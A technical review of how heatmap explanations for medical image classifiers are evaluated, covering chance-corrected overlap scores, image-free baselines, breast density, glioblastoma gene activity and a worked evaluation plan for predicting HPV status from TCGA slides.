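| Share of pixels in the target | Precision at 80% recall and 10% false positives |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 4% | 25% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

An AUROC computed from this one threshold is 0.85 in every row, so it does not show the problem. For the lesion covering 1% of the pixels, precision would reach 50% only if the false-positive rate fell from 10% to 0.8%. Small lesions are also hard to localise with coarse maps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind human readers on small findings and on those with complex shapes.

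### Chance levels

If the target covers a fraction $\pi$ of the image, a peak at a random position hits it with probability $\pi$, and a perfectly even map places a share $\pi$ of its attribution inside it. The chance level of AUPRC is also about $\pi$. A tolerance margin raises the chance level of the pointing game because it enlarges the target. For example, a round lesion with a radius of 10 pixels covers 0.6% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, but adding a margin of 15 pixels increases the target to 3.9%.

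Correcting for chance can change which of two heatmaps looks better:

| | Small lesion | Large lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image, $\pi$ | 1% | 4% |
| Share of the attribution, $E$ | 3% | 6% |
| Ratio to chance, $E/\pi$ | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Rescaled excess, $(E-\pi)/(1-\pi)$ | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The large lesion scores higher on the raw share, while the small one scores higher on the ratio. The two lesions score nearly the same on the rescaled excess, the correction that Baer and colleagues applied to AUPRC. The ratio is suitable for measuring how strongly the lesion stands out per pixel, and the excess for measuring how much attribution falls on it beyond chance. The ratio has a maximum of $1/\pi$, which is 100 for the small lesion and 25 for the large one, so a few tiny lesions can dominate an average of ratios.

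The chance level can differ from the area of the outline. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, recommend measuring it by scoring random maps in exactly the same way as the real ones. They compared heatmaps for ultrasound videos of the heart with outlines of the left ventricle on a 7 by 7 grid. A cell counted as ventricle if the outline covered more than 20% of it, which made the target larger than the outline. The measured chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles filled less of the grid.

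### Baselines that ignore the image

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map can beat these chance levels without any information about the image. Cole and colleagues scored a blurred spot at the centre of every photograph, using the same box score as for CAM:

| Dataset | Centred spot | CAM | Share of the remaining gap that CAM closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 56.8 | 63.0 | 14% |
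| ImageNet | 53.4 | 63.7 | 22% |
| iNatLoc500 | 42.8 | 60.2 | 30% |

CAM scores lowest on iNatLoc500, but using the image adds the most to its score there. That still accounts for only about 17 of its 60 points, so the 5 points gained with coarser labels are a larger improvement than they seem.

The pointing game has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on VOC07, a set of everyday photographs, while LRP scored 68.1% with one of the networks they tested. Pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on photographs where the objects were small and another category was present.

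In medical images, a better baseline uses the usual position of the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) averaged the outlines from its training and validation X-rays into one map and used that map for every test patient. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the average map had an AUPRC of 0.142, and only one of eight attribution methods, XRAI, did significantly better (0.224). For pneumonia, the average map scored 0.465, and only XRAI scored higher (0.519). As on iNatLoc500, networks trained directly on the annotations did best, with 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia.

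*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) uses a control that also accounts for size. It changes only the position of the box drawn from each heatmap, by shifting it, placing it at random or centring it. The strongest of these three placements is the baseline. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box always met the loosest criterion, which requires a tenth of the predicted box to lie inside the true one. CAM and Grad-CAM reliably beat the baseline on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. Each finding had 79 to 180 boxes, so the test could have missed small advantages.

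On another dataset, though, three radiologists beat this baseline on four to seven of the seven or eight findings when Qiu scored them against outlines by two others. Part of that range comes from the annotations. The three radiologists typically outlined about two thirds of the area that the other two did. With one way of drawing the boxes, swapping the two groups' roles lowered the count from seven findings to four.

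### Heatmaps in dense and other breasts

Lesion size and position matter most when an evaluator compares groups of patients, because lesions may differ between the groups. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined this for mammograms. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide the tumours. If heatmaps also got worse with density, they would be least useful for the patients whose images are hardest to read.

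The data came from CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of digitised film mammograms with lesions outlined by radiologists. Jaheen analysed 1,345 views of malignant lesions from 751 patients, and 632 of the views showed dense breasts. Three kinds of network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) were trained to tell malignant from benign lesions. Cross-validation was split by patient, so every heatmap came from a network that had not been trained on that patient's images. The attribution methods were Grad-CAM, integrated gradients with a black reference image, and occlusion with a blurred window 12.5 mm wide.

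In this version of the pointing game, the peak had to lie within 5 mm of the lesion. The other score, called energy lift, compares the attribution per pixel inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast $B$:

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B \setminus M|}.$$

An even map scores 0 whatever the lesion's size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. If the breast filled the whole image in the table of two lesions, the small lesion would score 1.6 bits and the large one 0.6. Mixing 1% of an even map into each heatmap keeps the score finite when a lesion gets no attribution.

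Before any adjustment, all three methods did worse in dense breasts. Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. A lower chance hit rate doesn't explain the difference, since random peaks would have hit lesions slightly more often in dense breasts.

But the lesions differed too. In dense breasts, 58.7% were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in other breasts, and calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. This alone would produce a gap of about $0.27 \times 1.81 \approx 0.5$ bits. Jaheen therefore used regression to compare similar cases, adjusting for the type and size of the lesion, the size of the breast, the view and a few other properties. A further model also adjusted for whether the classifier was right, how confident it was and how visible the lesion was. Visibility combined a radiologist's rating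 with an image filter that measures how much the lesion stands out from its surroundings. These are the gaps, with negative values meaning worse maps in dense breasts:

| Method | Hits per 100 lesions, unadjusted | Hits, similar cases | Energy lift, unadjusted | Energy lift, similar cases | Energy lift, also equal visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 | Above 0 |
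| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 | Above 0 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.18 |

Among similar cases, only occlusion's gap in energy lift remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.040$). Most of this gap came from EfficientNet, where it was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for ResNet-50. The gap also depended on the assumption that lesion type and the other properties affect all three attribution methods equally. A regression that allowed separate effects for each method fitted the data better and gave gaps of −0.17, −0.19 and −0.24 bits, none of which was significant.

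Density may still make heatmaps worse, despite these small gaps. Dense tissue would do so mainly by making lesions harder to see, so comparing only equally visible lesions removes the effect being studied. Even adjusting for lesion type may go too far, because density affects which lesions radiologists find. With adjustment only for breast size, view and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM still had a gap of −0.51 bits. The unadjusted gaps are the relevant ones for a hospital that wants to know which patients receive worse heatmaps.

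The classifiers seem to be part of the cause. Their AUROC was 0.755 in dense breasts and 0.820 in others. Jaheen also filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the effect with filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, and this difference persisted among similar cases. A heatmap with less attribution on the lesion may therefore accurately reflect a worse classifier. Networks with random weights showed no density gap, which also suggests that the gap comes from what the trained networks learned.

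These results may not apply to cancers that dense tissue hid completely, because the dataset contains only lesions that radiologists had found. Results may also differ on modern digital mammograms.

### Attention and gene activity in glioblastoma

Nobody can outline the evidence for a gene mutation on a tissue slide, but researchers can compare the heatmap with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity point by point. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used this measurement for breast cancer. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with it for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

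They combined attention pooling with six encoders: five large networks pretrained on tissue slides (CONCH v1.5, UNI v2, Virchow2, GigaPath and H-Optimus-1) and a ResNet50 pretrained on ordinary photographs. The targets were mutations in TP53 and IDH1, extra copies of EGFR and PDGFRA, and loss of CDKN2A. They trained the networks on slides from 171 patients. With a separate network for each target, the average AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 in cross-validation and from 0.68 to 0.76 on 107 patients from another collection. UNI v2 ranked fifth in cross-validation and first on the new patients.

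Srikanthan and colleagues then applied the networks to 18 other tumour samples with gene activity measured at about 69,000 spots. They did not compute correlation coefficients. For each of 87 signatures, which were single genes or groups of genes, they compared the 10% of spots with the most attention and the 10% with the least:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activity at high attention} - \text{mean activity at low attention}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

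| Kind of signature | Number | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways, such as DNA repair | 13 | 0.329 |
| Glioblastoma subtypes | 4 | 0.295 |
| Glioblastoma gene programs | 14 | 0.194 |
| Cell types | 12 | 0.068 |
| Single genes | 44 | 0.055 |

These differences are modest. If activity is normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.329 means a high-attention spot has the higher activity in 59% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for single genes is 52%. The researchers conclude that attention follows broad states of the tissue more closely than individual genes. Part of the contrast may come from measurement noise, which lowers $d$ and is larger for one gene than for an average over many.

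They report that 78% of the pathway comparisons were statistically significant. This is probably too high, because the test treats every spot as independent, although neighbouring spots have similar attention and gene activity. Shifting each attention map across the tissue and repeating the comparison would give a fairer chance level. But smoothness does not explain the whole result, because ResNet50 had the smoothest maps and the weakest association with pathways, 0.161 against an average of 0.363 for the other encoders.

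The association shows that the networks give more attention to tissue where, for example, more cells are dividing. The association isn't circular, since the gene measurements weren't used in training. But it doesn't show that the networks use cell division to predict a mutation. Dividing cells may be common in dense tumour tissue that the networks attend to for another reason. Srikanthan and colleagues acknowledge that shared features of the tissue could produce the association.

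The breast cancer experiment had a reference closer to ground truth, because its networks predicted the activity of the same gene that the researchers had measured at each point. In the glioblastoma study, nobody knows which pathway a correct map for a TP53 mutation should follow. GigaPath gave more attention to spots with active neuron genes ($d = 0.355$) and H-Optimus-1 gave less ($d = -0.200$). Their accuracy was similar, and both maps could be faithful to their own networks.

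Two controls would make the comparison more informative about the model. Training networks on shuffled labels would show how much of the association arises even when a network has learned nothing about the mutation. To test whether the prediction depends on the patches with the most cell division, researchers could remove them and compare the effect with that of removing random patches.

### Does overlap show that the network uses the lesion?

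The overlap between a heatmap and an expert's outline of a lesion is calculated without the classifier's output, so a high score doesn't show that the heatmap reflects how the classifier made its prediction. Many people still trust a classifier more when its heatmap lies on the lesion. Qiu tested a map that doesn't use the classifier at all. It highlights patches of an X-ray that look unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays, using a network trained without diagnoses. Its localization score was 0.50, between CAM's 0.48 and Grad-CAM's 0.53. Multiplying this map by one from the classifier raised the score to 0.60, but the product was the least faithful of the three methods that Qiu tested by covering parts of the image.

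XRAI, the best localizer in the study by Arun and colleagues, has a similar weakness. After they replaced all the learned weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients usually resemble each other.

Han and Kim tested the inference from overlap to trust directly. Their two models estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, so they predict a number instead of a class, but the argument is the same. They replaced the left ventricle in every frame with random pixels from elsewhere in the scan and compared the effect with that of replacing an equal area outside it:

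| | R(2+1)D, a convolutional network | VideoMAE, a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, relative to measured chance | 4.20 | 3.55 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control area | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Cases where replacing the ventricle or the highlighted area had no clear effect | 13% | 62% |
| AUROC of overlap for finding cases that depend on the ventricle | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The models' overlap scores differ by 18%, but their dependence on the ventricle differs threefold. For VideoMAE, overlap did not show which predictions depended on the ventricle. In the 62% of cases where replacing the ventricle had no clear effect, the heatmaps still overlapped it at 3.39 times chance. The comparison between the models is imperfect because Han and Kim used Grad-CAM for one and a different method for the other. The results also depend on how the ventricle is removed. When Han and Kim replaced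 it only in the two frames with outlines, VideoMAE's estimate changed no more than when they replaced the control area, presumably because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle.

Training can also increase a heatmap's overlap with expert annotations without consistently improving its faithfulness. Akter and colleagues trained a second network to give consistent heatmaps when they flipped or cropped the brain scans. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score on a third faithfulness test stayed at 0.57.

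Poor overlap is equally weak evidence against a heatmap. The first network was 95% accurate for pituitary tumours, but only 3% of the attribution lay inside the outline. In this dataset, the anatomy visible in the chosen slice can reveal the type of tumour, so the network may have identified the type without using the tumour itself. Small tumour size could also explain some of the low share, and the study does not report the share expected by chance. Evidence outside a lesion can also be legitimate. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, point out that a model predicting cancer several years ahead may have to rely on general properties of the breast, because there is no lesion yet.

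Pathologists need to know both whether the highlighted region affects the prediction and whether the explanation makes sense to an expert. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) call these properties causal validity and causability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. A heatmap that correctly shows a network relying on the edge of a slide has causal validity but little causability. Comparing a heatmap with an expert's outline helps assess only causability.

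To test causal validity on annotated images, an evaluator can use the same test as for the printed tag on minority images, but replace the lesion, the highlighted area outside it and a control area in separate copies. If replacing the highlighted area affects the classifier's output more than replacing the control area does, and replacing the lesion doesn't, the heatmap shows evidence that lies outside the expert's outline. This happened in 3% to 5% of Han and Kim's adult cases. If neither replacement has more effect than the control, the replacement may have been too limited, as with the two frames of the heart video, so the evaluator should try a larger one before concluding that the heatmap is wrong.

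## Working through one dataset that has all three problems

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes some cancers of the head and neck. Patients with these cancers tend to live longer than other patients with head and neck cancer, and doctors consider HPV status when choosing a treatment. Although experts can outline a tumour on a slide, they cannot mark the evidence that HPV caused it. Hense and colleagues trained networks to predict HPV status from 433 slides of head and neck tumours in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data.

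Only 43 of the slides, or 9.9%, are HPV-positive. If the slides are of average size for the study, they contain about 4.5 million patches, none of which has its own label.

### Why there is no ground truth for the patches

HPV-positive tumours have nuclei that look dark, and they usually grow from the crypts of the tonsils, produce no keratin and lie in tissue full of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. HPV-negative tumours more often start at the surface and produce keratin. According to *An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (2022), none of the known differences is distinct enough for a diagnosis, so laboratories use antibody stains or search for the virus's genes. *CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) also states that the two kinds of tumour overlap too much for people to tell them apart reliably on routine slides.

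A pathologist could still outline lymphocytes and keratin, but these outlines would mark only the typical signs of each class, and a network might use others.

Even the slide labels may be wrong. A common stain detects p16, a protein that infected tumour cells usually overproduce, but other tumours can produce it too. In *A Weakly Supervised Approach for HPV Status Prediction in Oropharyngeal Carcinoma*, p16 and the molecular test disagreed for some patients, and in several of these cases the network's prediction matched the molecular test. *Analysis of The Cancer Genome Atlas sequencing data reveals novel properties* (Nulton, Olex and colleagues, 2017) reports HPV RNA in 72 of 520 TCGA head and neck tumours, or 13.8%. At that rate, 433 slides would include about 60 positives instead of 43. The choice of slides may explain the gap, but some slides labelled negative could also come from infected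 tumours. If a network correctly classified those slides as positive, its predictions would be counted as false positives.

### Removal scores for HPV

Attention pooling and the transformer both had a test AUROC of 0.88. These are the areas that Hense and colleagues report from their removal test, with standard deviations across slides, and a lower area is better.

| Method | Attention pooling | Transformer |
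|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.75 ± 0.23 |
| Single | 0.78 ± 0.23 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 ± 0.25 | 0.87 ± 0.20 |
| Attention | 0.94 ± 0.18 | 0.95 ± 0.15 |
| Random | 0.97 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |

LRP did best with both networks, and attention was not significantly better than random scores. With the transformer, removing the patches ranked highest by integrated gradients had no more effect than removing random ones.

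The AUROC of 0.88 is probably somewhat optimistic. Hense and colleagues divided the slides into three parts, trained on two, and used the third both to choose the training settings and to test the network. Each part holds only about 14 positive slides, so the chosen settings could have scored best partly by luck. They also left out slides with more than 24,000 patches. In the 2026 follow-up, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used separate data for choosing and testing, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. Their encoders were newer, so the comparison doesn't measure the earlier bias, but networks can evidently do well on this task without being tested on the data used to choose their settings.

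### Two misclassified slides

Hense and colleagues also examined two slides that the transformer got wrong. In the caption of the first slide's heatmap, they write that the transformer wrongly classified the slide as HPV-negative, but in the main text they call it a false positive. It is almost certainly a false negative, because they report an output close to 0, which fits the caption.

In this slide, LRP marked the tumour's border as evidence for an HPV infection and the inside of the tumour as stronger evidence against it. A pathologist found more lymphocytes at the border, which is a known sign of HPV. Single, which tests each patch alone, gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97, although the output for the whole slide was near 0. Hense and colleagues saw the same pattern in other slides, which may explain why Single did badly with this transformer.

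The other slide is a real false positive. The tumour is HPV-negative, but the network's output was 0.9997, higher than for the two correctly classified positive slides they show (0.92 and 0.90). They attribute the mistake to small tumour cells with dark nuclei and dense lymphocytes, which make the tumour look HPV-positive. The heatmap is easy to misread because red marks evidence for the negative class, but in the heatmaps of the two correctly classified slides it marks evidence for the positive class. Testing this tumour for HPV RNA would also be worthwhile.

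Both accounts are plausible, but nobody tested them. If the first heatmap is right, removing the patches inside the tumour should raise the HPV-positive output, while removing the same number of random patches should not. The pathologist's finding is weak support because the heatmap had already drawn attention to the border.

### Different strategies for different tumours

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues looked for patterns across all the positive slides, using a transformer with an AUROC of 0.90. They took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores from each slide, counted the types of cell in them with software, and clustered the slides by the result. One slide formed a cluster of its own. The others fell into four groups:

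| Group | Highlighted patches | Further finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many inflammatory cells inside the tumour (44% of cells) | A known sign of HPV |
| 2 | Many inflammatory cells outside the tumour | All the tumours came from the tonsil |
| 3 | Mostly tumour cells (74%) | Five slides had no typical signs of HPV |
| 4 | No feature stood out | None |

They suggest that the network recognised the tonsil in group 2 and may have found patterns in group 3 that the pathologist did not recognise. The five slides in group 3 looked like HPV-negative tumours, with keratin and few lymphocytes. But wrong labels or staining differences between hospitals could also explain them, and the suggestion applies only to slides the network classified correctly.

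The groups need a control, because if a slide is mostly tumour, any 10% of its patches will contain mostly tumour cells. Clustering random patches from the same slides would show how much the groups reflect the network's selection of patches rather than the tissue on the slide.

The tonsil is a more serious concern. *Spatial organization of HPV-associated immune programs across tissue compartments in oropharyngeal cancer* counts 77 TCGA tumours from the oropharynx, the part of the throat that includes the tonsils and the base of the tongue. Using the labels of Nulton and colleagues, 51 of them are HPV-positive. A rule that calls every tumour from the oropharynx positive would therefore find 51 of the 72 positive tumours and wrongly flag 26 of the 448 negative ones. Its AUROC can be calculated from these counts:

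$$\frac12\left(\frac{51}{72}+\frac{422}{448}\right)\approx 0.83 .$$

Most of a network's AUROC of 0.88 could therefore come from recognising where the tumour grew. A heatmap that highlighted normal tonsil tissue would then be faithful to the network, but a pathologist would learn little about the virus from it.

### What the average hides about positive slides

Hense and colleagues scored only correctly classified slides and averaged the scores over both classes. Their appendix contains more curves and heatmaps, but neither it nor the follow-up gives scores by class.

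The reported averages and standard deviations still limit what the class averages can be. Suppose a tenth of the scored slides are positive, and write $P$ and $N$ for the average areas of the positive and negative slides. If $s$ is the standard deviation over all slides, then

$$\text{average} = 0.1\,P + 0.9\,N, \qquad 0.09\,(N-P)^2 \le s^2 ,$$

because the difference between the classes cannot account for more than the whole variance. Since no area exceeds about 1, the transformer's scores allow these ranges:

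| Method | Reported average | Calculated range for positive slides | Calculated range for negative slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.06 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| Single | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Attention | 0.95 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.00 | About 1.00 |

LRP therefore did better than Single on the negative slides. On the positive slides, which interest doctors most, it could have been much better or much worse than Single. The row for random scores is more reassuring. Random removal hardly changed the output for positive slides, so a good attribution had plenty of room to lower it.

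The same area may also mean different things for the two classes. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, used an image generator to make tissue patches resemble the other class, and recorded a network's output for the whole slide. When they edited half of the patches in HPV-positive slides, the probability of "negative" came close to 1. In HPV-negative slides, the probability of "positive" passed 0.5 only after they had edited half of the patches, and it reached about 0.7 when they had edited all of them. This network's negative predictions were harder to change than its positive ones, although the generator may also be worse at producing HPV-positive tissue.

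### How many positive slides are left

In five-fold cross-validation, one test fold holds about 9 positive and 78 negative slides. Neither study reports the standard deviation for positive slides alone, so the calculations below use LRP's overall value of 0.23. They also cover the case of a classifier that misses a third of the positives, which is realistic because the network in *CLEAR-HPV* had a recall of 0.67 on TCGA slides.

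| Slides scored | Number | Calculated standard error | Calculated 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, one fold | 78 | 0.03 | ±0.05 |
| Positive, one fold | 9 | 0.08 | ±0.18 |
| Positive, one fold, a third missed | 6 | 0.09 | ±0.24 |
| Positive, all folds | 43 | 0.04 | ±0.07 |
| Positive, all folds, a third missed | 29 | 0.04 | ±0.09 |

With six positive slides, an average area of 0.75 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.51 to 0.99. Combining the test results from all five folds reduces this uncertainty far more than any refinement of the score.

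A paired comparison also helps. Every slide has a score for both methods, so the evaluator can subtract one from the other and average the differences. If the scores of two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $r$ across slides, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\,r\,s_1 s_2} .$$

For LRP and Single with the transformer, the standard deviation of the per-slide differences is 0.26 if the scores are uncorrelated, 0.20 if $r=0.5$ and 0.15 if $r=0.8$. Suppose the gap for positive slides equals the overall gap of 0.17. With nine slides, a correlation of 0.5 is enough for a significant result, because the margin of error is then 0.15. With six slides, the margin at that correlation is 0.21, and the correlation has to be about 0.8 for the result to be significant. With attention pooling, the overall gap is only 0.07.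 Detecting it would take about 20 positive slides if $r=0.8$ and about 46 if $r=0.5$, which is more than the dataset contains.

Rank-based tests, such as the Wilcoxon test in the follow-up, have a stricter limit. With six slides, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^6$, or 0.031, even if LRP does better on every slide. Hense and colleagues compared LRP with five alternatives and used a Bonferroni correction, which would raise this value to 0.16. Such a test needs at least eight positive slides to find a significant advantage for LRP after this correction.

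Pairing cannot recover the positives that the classifier missed, because a study limited to correctly classified slides excludes them for every method. The evaluator can include them by explaining the HPV-positive output for all slides. In a missed positive slide, this output starts near 0, so removing the supporting patches can hardly lower it. Removing the patches with the lowest attributions first is more informative, because the output should rise if those patches were evidence against HPV.

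### An evaluation plan for the HPV slides

The steps below combine methods from the published studies with some further checks. The numerical cut-offs are rules of thumb.

1. **State the question.** Ask which patches raise or lower this network's HPV-positive output, and explain that output for every slide. If the real question is how HPV changes tissue, stop here, because an attribution only describes the network.

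2. **Check the labels.** Compare them with the RNA results of Nulton and colleagues, correct clear errors and set aside patients whose status remains uncertain. If more than about five patients have the wrong label, do not explain an existing network trained on the old labels. Train a new one first.

3. **Split the slides by patient.** Use five folds with equal shares of positives, and choose the training settings on a fold that is not the test fold. Each positive slide then gets exactly one test score. Keep slides from the same hospital together where possible. If nearly all positives come from one or two hospitals, the network could be recognising their staining, and the evaluator needs slides from elsewhere before going on.

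4. **Compare the classifier with the tumour site.** Report recall as well as AUROC, and calculate the AUROC of the site-only rule on the same patients. Then test the network on tumours from the oropharynx alone. If slides exist for all 51 positive and 26 negative tumours, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of about 0.11. If the result is indistinguishable from 0.5, stop interpreting the heatmaps as evidence about HPV.

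5. **Plant a feature that the network has to use.** Choose a tenth of the slides at random, add a faint mark to 50 patches in each, and train a separate network to recognise these slides. Its AUROC on new slides should be close to 1, and removing the marked patches should reverse its predictions. Then drop every attribution method that doesn't rank the marked patches near the top. If none is left, there is no point in explaining the HPV network with them.

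6. **Remove random patches from each class.** This shows how much the output depends on the number of patches. If many positive slides change class after losing a random half of their patches, a removal test would confuse the size of the slide with its content. The evaluator should then retrain the network on slides of varying size before continuing.

7. **Run the removal test in both directions.** Include LRP, Single, integrated gradients, attention, random scores and a map of lymphocyte density that ignores the network. Begin with steps of 10, 20 and 50 patches, because steps of 1% are too coarse for small regions. Choose one main comparison in advance, such as LRP against Single on positive patients, and report the paired difference separately for each class and for right and wrong predictions. If the interval for positive patients includes zero, do not name a winner for them, even if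 one method leads clearly on the negatives.

8. **Repeat the training.** Train with several seeds and resampled patients, and compare the maps for the same slides. If a region is prominent in only one of ten networks, it may describe that network correctly, but it is not a finding about HPV.

9. **Test the interpretation.** If lymphocytes at the tumour's border seem to matter, remove those patches from slides that did not suggest the idea, and remove equally many other tumour patches as a control. Drop the interpretation if the effects are the same. Edited images can test features that fill the whole slide, but pathologists should check them without knowing which image is the original. In *SCALE*, six pathologists did this for 30 cases from several tasks, including HPV. In 58 of 60 assessments, they judged the edited image closer to the intended class. This shows that the edits look right,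 but only the network's output can show whether it uses the edited features.

10. **Use patients from another collection.** The head and neck slides from CPTAC, which Qin and colleagues used in *CLEAR-HPV*, come from 112 HPV-negative patients, so they can reveal false positives but no missed infections. *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education* tested in the opposite direction. A classifier trained on 362 slides from one institution had an AUROC of 0.83 on 405 TCGA slides, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.89. Some of what it learned therefore carries over between hospitals, but the site-only rule reaches the same AUROC. A new collection should include HPV-negative tumours from the tonsil and HPV-positive tumours from other sites. If the best attribution method on TCGA loses its lead there, recommend it only for the TCGA network.
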